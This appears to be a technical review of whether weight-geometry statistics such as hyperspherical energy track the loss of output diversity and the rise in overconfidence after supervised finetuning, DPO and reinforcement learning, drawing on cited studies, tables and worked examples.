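Researchers now usually measure variety within a prompt by sampling several answers, converting each to a vector with a separate embedding model, and averaging one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs. A score of zero means all the answers say the same thing. Evidence on variety across prompts is scarcer. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced variety both within and across prompts.

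### How much diversity each stage removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 public checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its Think version learned from reasoning written by two larger models. Its Instruct version started from Think's supervised checkpoint and trained on answers from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero versions skipped supervised finetuning and DPO. The table gives each change in semantic diversity as a percentage of the base model's.

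| Version | Supervised finetuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average) | – | – | −7 | 93 |

DPO removed a lot of diversity from Instruct but little from Think, which had little left. On GSM8K, though, it slightly raised Instruct's diversity. Supervised finetuning doesn't always reduce diversity either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models start more varied than the target text, and that finetuning can bring models closer to the target's diversity whether they start above or below it.

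A model's answers can become more varied in wording while becoming more similar in meaning. On story prompts, Think's semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a length-corrected count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. RoPO's gain in Distinct-n could therefore have come without more varied ideas.

Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison with only correct answers, about 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following test and around 60% on mathematics, but less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A weight statistic that correlates with total diversity might therefore just be tracking accuracy.

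### Do crowded neurons make text repetitive?

Yang and colleagues propose that DPO crowds neuron vectors together, that this crowding makes the model's internal representations redundant, and that the redundancy makes its text repetitive. Their direct evidence covers only the crowding, which they infer from the small rise in energy discussed earlier. The other two steps sound more natural than they are because "diversity" can describe varied text and is also Liu and colleagues' word for how well neurons spread over a sphere.

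Crowded neurons need not produce redundant outputs. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of a layer's inputs, the covariance of its outputs is $W^\top C\,W$, so redundancy depends on the inputs as well as the angles. The perpendicular neuron vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give identical outputs if the two input coordinates are always equal. The vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are only 45 degrees apart, but their outputs are uncorrelated if

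$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

It is better to measure the representations themselves. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, computed the effective rank of a model's final hidden states,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction holds 97% of the variance and three others hold 1% each, it is about 1.2. Li and colleagues report that supervised finetuning and DPO expand the representations into more directions, whereas reinforcement learning with checkable rewards compresses them. The redundancy argument needs DPO to compress them.

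*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite, that preference tuning makes hidden states more alike. But its stage-by-stage figures cover only supervised training, so the size of preference tuning's effect is unclear. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) suggests that DPO may preserve more of the inherited representations than supervised finetuning does. The evidence that DPO makes hidden states more redundant is therefore weak.

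Supervised finetuning is a bigger problem for the argument. Yang and colleagues found that it lowered the energy, which should make answers more varied, but in Olmo 3 it removed more diversity than any other training stage. The two results come from different models trained on different data, so the conflict isn't decisive.

How varied a model's text is depends on how sharply its probabilities peak, as well as on how redundant its representations are. Suppose two possible next words have scores of 1 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Tripling every weight in the output layer changes the scores to 3 and 0 and the probabilities to 95% and 5%, but leaves the layer's angles and energy unchanged.

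Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that something like this happens in finetuning. When a simple linear classifier's training examples are perfectly separable, gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector, so the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. They think large models may become overconfident in a similar way, and the energy would not reflect this overconfidence.

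A model's answers can also become more varied without any change to its weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the tuned Llama's sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5, which flattens its output probabilities. On questions with many valid answers, the share of those answers it gave at least once in 128 attempts rose from 20% to 33%. Comparisons between models therefore need fixed sampling settings.

### LoRA and weight averaging

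No published study seems to have correlated hyperspherical energy, or any other statistic of the angles between neuron vectors, with answer diversity across tuned models. The closest evidence comes from experiments that limit how far finetuning moves the weights, or that move them partway back afterward.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) counted the different solutions among 50 attempts at HumanEval problems. Fully finetuned models produced fewer than the base model, and LoRA models fell in between. The count is crude because renaming a variable is enough to make a solution count as different. The paper didn't measure angles, but LoRA doesn't hold them fixed, so the simpler explanation for why LoRA keeps more diversity than full finetuning is that it changes the model's behaviour less. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that LoRA shifts a model's word probabilities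 less than full finetuning does.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mixed the weights of base models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. In the simplest form of mixing,

$$W(\lambda)=W_0+\lambda\,(W_{\text{tuned}}-W_0),$$

the distance from the base model is proportional to $\lambda$. On NoveltyBench, which counts distinct ideas in answers to open-ended prompts, some mixtures of Gemma-3-12B offered a better combination of variety and usefulness than either parent. On SimBench, where a model predicts how groups of people spread their answers, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the tuned one.

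Dang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on school mathematics in a supervised run. As training went on, the model solved more problems on a single attempt, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32) soon began to fall. Its solutions also became less varied in their final answers, calculations and meaning. Averaging an early and a late checkpoint from the run produced a model that did better than the late checkpoint on both single and repeated attempts.

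Two models can have the same score with one attempt per problem but different scores with four. A model that solves each of two problems half the time averages 50% with one attempt and 94% with four. A model that solves one problem 90% of the time and the other 10% also averages 50% with one attempt, but only 67% with four.

However, pass@k doesn't really measure diversity. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that it depends on the total probability of correct answers, not on how that probability is spread among them. A model that gives one correct solution half the time has the same pass@4 as a model that gives each of five correct solutions a tenth of the time.

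Averaging reduces the distance from the earlier weights and also tends to bring the angles back towards their earlier values, so it can't show which of these two changes matters.

### Where the change happens

Zhang and colleagues' layer experiment is more informative because it restored the same number of layers in different places. They used a toy task, such as naming a random whole number from 0 to 5, to choose which layers to restore. They picked the block that made the valid answers most evenly likely while keeping at least 90% of the tuned model's probability on them.

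The table shows results on 40 open-ended questions, with 128 attempts at each. The last three rows for each model show results after restoring the same number of layers, 6 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

| Version | Llama, correct (%) | Llama, valid answers found (%) | Gemma, correct (%) | Gemma, valid answers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 98.6 | 20.4 | 99.4 | 9.6 |
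| Average of base and tuned weights | 98.1 | 28.5 | 99.3 | 12.1 |
| Earliest layers restored | 97.0 | 20.1 | 99.2 | 9.4 |
| Latest layers restored | 90.1 | 27.4 | 95.1 | 23.0 |
| Chosen layers restored | 96.8 | 46.1 | 97.8 | 30.7 |

(The table omits Qwen2.5-7B. The chosen layers reported for it run to the end of the network, so they should be identical to the latest layers, but the two rows have very different scores.)

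Total distance from the base model doesn't explain these results well. If all of Llama's layers had moved equally far, restoring six of them would cut the total distance by about 10%. The weight average cut it by 85% according to the paper's formula, or by 15% if the formula swaps the two models, as the scores suggest. Either way, the weight average cut the distance by more than restoring six layers would have, but recovered less than a third as much variety. The six layers may have moved further than the others, but Zhang and colleagues don't report whether they did.

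The results also fit poorly with the energy argument. In Yang and colleagues' 2025 plot, DPO raises the energy in layers 0 and 1. Restoring Llama's first six layers returned their energy exactly to the base model's value but did not make the answers more varied. Angles in the middle layers could still matter, but restoring a layer can't isolate their effect because it also resets the layer's lengths, singular values and everything else. A cleaner test would be to measure diversity while shrinking the rotations in a model trained with orthogonal finetuning, but nobody seems to have done this.

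### Causes in the data and the objective

Preference tuning can make answers uniform even if no neurons crowd together. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives both the same probability. The odds of preferring A are then 1.5, and the optimal DPO policy raises them to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, A is 58 times as likely as B, so the model answers A 98% of the time.

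*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a general result of this kind and attributes it to the form of the KL penalty. The penalty combines a reward for spreading probability widely (entropy) with a reward for staying close to the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of both. The paper proposes a method that sets the two strengths separately. With an entropy strength of 1, the model in the example would answer A 60% of the time, matching the population.

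The preference data may be biased as well. If annotators like familiar-sounding text, the reward might include a term $\gamma\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which is larger for answers the reference model finds likely. Among equally good answers, the best solution is then

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\gamma/\beta}.$$

With $\gamma=\beta$, answers that started with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end at 78%, 20% and 2%. A mild preference for familiar answers is enough to cause this shift, because $\beta$ is usually small.

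Karouzos and colleagues consider the source of the training answers more important. Diversity recovered from 38% to 62% of the base model's level when training continued from Think's supervised checkpoint on Instruct's broader data. Those data also differ in other ways, such as omitting the written reasoning, so the number of sources may not fully explain the recovery. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* found that adapting models to a new domain with machine-made labels improved their performance there but made their answers more uniform. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several remedies that change the data, including one that favours good but rare answers when building preference pairs.

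The effect of training without a KL penalty is less clear. Dang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning without the penalty eventually settles on a single answer even when several are equally good. Yet Olmo's RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity after training without one. The proof describes the result of training indefinitely, and these runs may have stopped long before that point.

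The Olmo checkpoints would also allow a direct test of the weight statistics. Between Think's supervised checkpoint and Instruct's, the weights probably moved further from the base model while the answers became more varied, so greater distance should not mean less diversity in this case. If the energy fell between those two checkpoints and rose again when DPO reduced Instruct's diversity, the redundancy argument would have its first real support.

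## Do weight statistics track calibration?

Preference tuning often makes a model overconfident, even when its accuracy barely changes. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 with first describing the problem. Recent models still have it. Hu and colleagues tested Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, before and after its developer's full post-training. Accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%, while the expected calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.53. On graduate-level science questions, post-training raised the average confidence of Gemma models from about 40% to over 90%.

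Full post-training includes supervised finetuning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of preference tuning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one with supervised finetuning, and one with supervised finetuning and DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were much better calibrated.

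They explain this by the training loss, which in pretraining and supervised finetuning is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right answer. Suppose a model is 70% confident on two-option questions that it gets right 60% of the time. Its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, and they argue that pretraining finds the easy adjustments. DPO's loss depends on how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, not on how often the model is right, so it doesn't prevent miscalibration, though DPO need not cause it.

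In one experiment, DPO even lowered the calibration error. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data, which covered the seven tasks they tested. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning and was poorly calibrated. AUROC, in the last column, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

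| Version | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised finetuning | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 |

After DPO, the model's confidence was closer to its accuracy on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Xie and colleagues attribute the 4.6-point drop in calibration error to higher accuracy. Accuracy rose by 3.1 points, which could explain about two thirds of the drop if the model was overconfident throughout and its confidence stayed the same. A weight statistic could therefore track calibration error without tracking how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, or the reverse.

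### Confidence in probabilities and in words

All the figures so far come from a model's output probabilities. A user of a chatbot usually can't see those and has to ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured both kinds of confidence in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The table averages the calibration errors on MMLU over the six pairs.

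| Source of the confidence | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each answer letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked about an answer | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Percentage stated in words | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Choice from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Tuning made every measure worse, and most of the harm came from the training itself, not the chat format. Stated confidence was much less accurate than the probabilities. This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues (2023), who found that instruction-tuned models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words. The difference may come from the test, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that agrees with every option does very badly. If it claimed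 90% confidence in each, its calibration error would be 0.65.

They also showed each model the same answer once as its own reply and once in the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked, and calibration error was 10 to 26 points higher. The weights are identical in both cases, so no weight statistic can account for the difference. At best, such a statistic could track calibration under one fixed prompt format.

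### Doubling the output matrix

Even with a fixed prompt, the angles don't determine calibration. As the tripling example in the discussion of diversity showed, scaling up the output matrix sharpens a model's probabilities without changing any angle. With two possible answers, only the gap between their scores (logits) matters, so doubling the matrix turns logits of (1, 0) into (2, 0) and raises the first answer's probability from 73% to 88%:

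$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1}}=0.73,\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}=0.88 .$$

The chosen answer stays the same, but a model that gets 73% of such questions right has gone from perfectly calibrated to 15 points overconfident.

The singular values of the output matrix and its norm all double, but neither is a reliable sign of overconfidence. Halving the scaling factors in the normalisation step before the output matrix would cancel the doubling, and the model would then compute exactly what it did at the start.

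Rotation can also change confidence. Suppose the output vectors for two answers are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the residual stream ends at (1, 0). The logits are then 1 and 0, which gives 73% confidence in the first answer. Turning both output vectors 45 degrees counterclockwise changes the logits to 0.71 and −0.71 and raises confidence to 80%. The vectors' lengths, the angle between them and the singular values of the output matrix stay the same. Orthogonal finetuning can make changes like this, so it could leave a model overconfident while keeping the energy constant.

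Energy has one direct link to confidence, but it is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The gap between two logits is the inner product of the final state with the difference between the two output vectors. If all three vectors have length one, the gap can't exceed the distance between the output vectors. Perpendicular vectors are 1.41 apart, which allows up to 80% confidence, while vectors at 45 degrees are 0.77 apart, which allows only 68%. Moving the output vectors closer together raises the energy and, other things equal, makes the model less confident. Yang and colleagues measured energy in the query and value matrices, where no such simple rule applies.

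### What a single temperature can repair

The standard fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, fitted on questions with known answers. A temperature of 2 undoes the doubling by turning logits of (2, 0) back into (1, 0).

Calibration is harder to restore in real models. Xiao and colleagues fitted a temperature to four models tuned with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback, and compared this with brief further finetuning on 3,000 exam questions. They tested both methods on similar questions and on a different exam, ARC-Challenge. The table shows the calibration errors.

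| Model | Similar questions: as tuned | One temperature | Further finetuning | ARC: as tuned | One temperature | Further finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

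On similar questions, a single temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the calibration error. Roughly half of the miscalibration therefore looks like the effect of multiplying the output matrix by a constant, which no angle statistic would detect. Tuning may have lengthened the output vectors, or it may have turned the final states towards the favoured answers. On ARC, the temperature removed 74% of Vicuna's error but only 12% of Olmo's.

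A single temperature can't correct both overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a model choosing between two options is right 70% of the time, both when it is 90% confident and when it is 60% confident. A temperature of 2.6 lowers the 90% to 70%, but it also lowers the 60% to 54%. Different tasks can also need opposite corrections. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models reasoning step by step were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on a harder set of problems.

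Temperature scaling also can't fix a model that is more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. With two options, it leaves the questions in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC doesn't change. It never changes which answer is most likely, so it can't improve accuracy either.

The mixtures of base and tuned weights described earlier can be more accurate and better calibrated than the tuned model. In Hu and colleagues' Gemma-3-12B mixtures, calibration error on MMLU-Pro rose steadily as the mixture moved from the base weights to the tuned weights.

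| Share of the way to the tuned weights | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy (%) | 42.4 | 43.0 | 44.1 | 44.0 | 43.2 | 41.4 | 39.8 |

Distance from the base model tracks calibration very well here, but so would any other quantity that grows steadily along the line from the base weights to the tuned weights. The pattern also differs between models, so a distance limit that suits one could be quite wrong for another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the calibration error on the science questions was only 0.065 when the weights were 70% of the way to the tuned model and 0.320 at the end, so most of the error appeared in the last 30% of the distance.

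### Neurons that regulate confidence

Pretrained language models also have an internal mechanism that works somewhat like a temperature. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropy neurons, a small group of hidden units in the last feed-forward block. Each adds a large vector to the residual stream, but in a direction that the output matrix maps almost to zero. In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, and about the last dozen singular values of the output matrix are almost zero.

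The added vector hardly affects the logits directly, but it makes the residual stream larger. The final normalisation step then divides the stream by its size, which shrinks everything else in it and brings the logits closer together.

Suppose, for example, that normalisation scales every state to length 1 and that the logit gap is twice the first coordinate. The state (1, 0) then gives a gap of 2 and a confidence of 88%. If an entropy neuron adds (0, 1.73), the state's length becomes 2, and normalisation turns it into (0.5, 0.87), which lowers the gap to 1 and the confidence to 73%. This has the same effect as a temperature of 2, except that the neuron can respond differently to each input.

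To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activity and measured how the loss changed, then repeated the test with the normalisation held fixed. Holding it fixed removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 random neurons. One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge, because it slightly worsens correct predictions but prevents very large losses on confident mistakes. When a passage repeated and the model became very sure of the next word, suppressing this neuron's extra activity cut the entropy of its predictions by up to 70%.

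The relevant weight statistic is the share of a unit's outgoing weights that lies in those weak directions:

$$\rho_i=\frac{\|V_0^\top u_i\|}{\|u_i\|}.$$

Here $u_i$ holds the outgoing weights of unit $i$, and $V_0$ holds the input directions to which the output matrix responds least. Because $\rho_i$ is the cosine of the angle between $u_i$ and the span of $V_0$, which come from different layers, it can't be determined from each layer's own energy, Gram matrix and singular values. Orthogonal finetuning of the output matrix alone would preserve all three, but it would turn the weak directions away from the entropy neurons. The neurons' large output vectors would then interfere with the logits. Rotating the whole residual stream preserves the model's function and leaves $\rho_i$ unchanged.

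Post-training seems to leave these neurons' weights mostly unchanged. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared five pairs of models, before and after tuning, from the Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. In each model, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest outgoing weights and picked the ten with the most even effect across the vocabulary. Eight to ten of these neurons were the same within each pair. Among the shared neurons, a ratio based on weight size and evenness changed by less than 2% of its typical value.

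Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain why tuned models differ in confidence. Their comparison covers only weights, so it doesn't quite support this. An entropy neuron could keep the same outgoing weights but become less active after tuning, which would make the model more confident. GPT-2's insult-promoting units became less active in this way after DPO. A better test would be to copy the entropy neurons' activity from the base model into the tuned one on the same questions and check whether confidence falls. Still, if post-training changes confidence a lot but barely changes these weights, their angle to the output matrix is unlikely to track calibration.

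### Calibration when the angles stay fixed

No published study seems to have measured a language model's calibration after orthogonal finetuning, RoPO or any other method that only rotates its weights, though a paper on another subject could include such measurements. The closest studies use "orthogonal" in other senses.

*OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) makes each update to a layer perpendicular to that layer's current weights, taken as one long vector. It claims to be the first work to test whether such updates improve calibration. The updates mainly stop a layer from growing by scaling up its existing weights, since a perpendicular step 1% as long as the weight vector lengthens that vector by only 0.005%. They don't preserve the angles between neurons, so if the method works by limiting growth, it supports controlling the weights' scale rather than those angles.

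Angles have a clearer role in models such as CLIP, which match images to text descriptions. CLIP scales the image vector and each description's vector to length one and uses the cosines between them, times a fixed factor, as logits. Vector length therefore can't affect confidence. *O-TPT* (2025) tunes the prompts for such models while pushing the description vectors towards right angles to each other, and reports better calibration than earlier prompt-tuning methods. On a set of food photographs, it corrected the underconfidence that one earlier method had left, which fits the rule that vectors further apart allow larger logit gaps.

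Right angles may not be the best target even for the vectors that a model computes from its prompts. *SoC* (2026) reports that a second tuning step raised the calibration error by 39% with O-TPT, which pushes these vectors toward right angles, and by about 23% with SoC's own, different constraint. Both methods constrain these vectors, so neither result shows how fixing the angles between weights would affect calibration.

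A direct test would be fairly easy to run on the models that Huang and colleagues trained with orthogonal finetuning. Shrinking the learned rotations keeps the energy constant, so measuring calibration at several rotation sizes would show how much calibration varies without any change in energy. For preference tuning, measuring calibration in RoPO and in DPO at $\beta=0.3$ would compare fixed and free angles in two models whose outputs stay about equally close to the reference model's.
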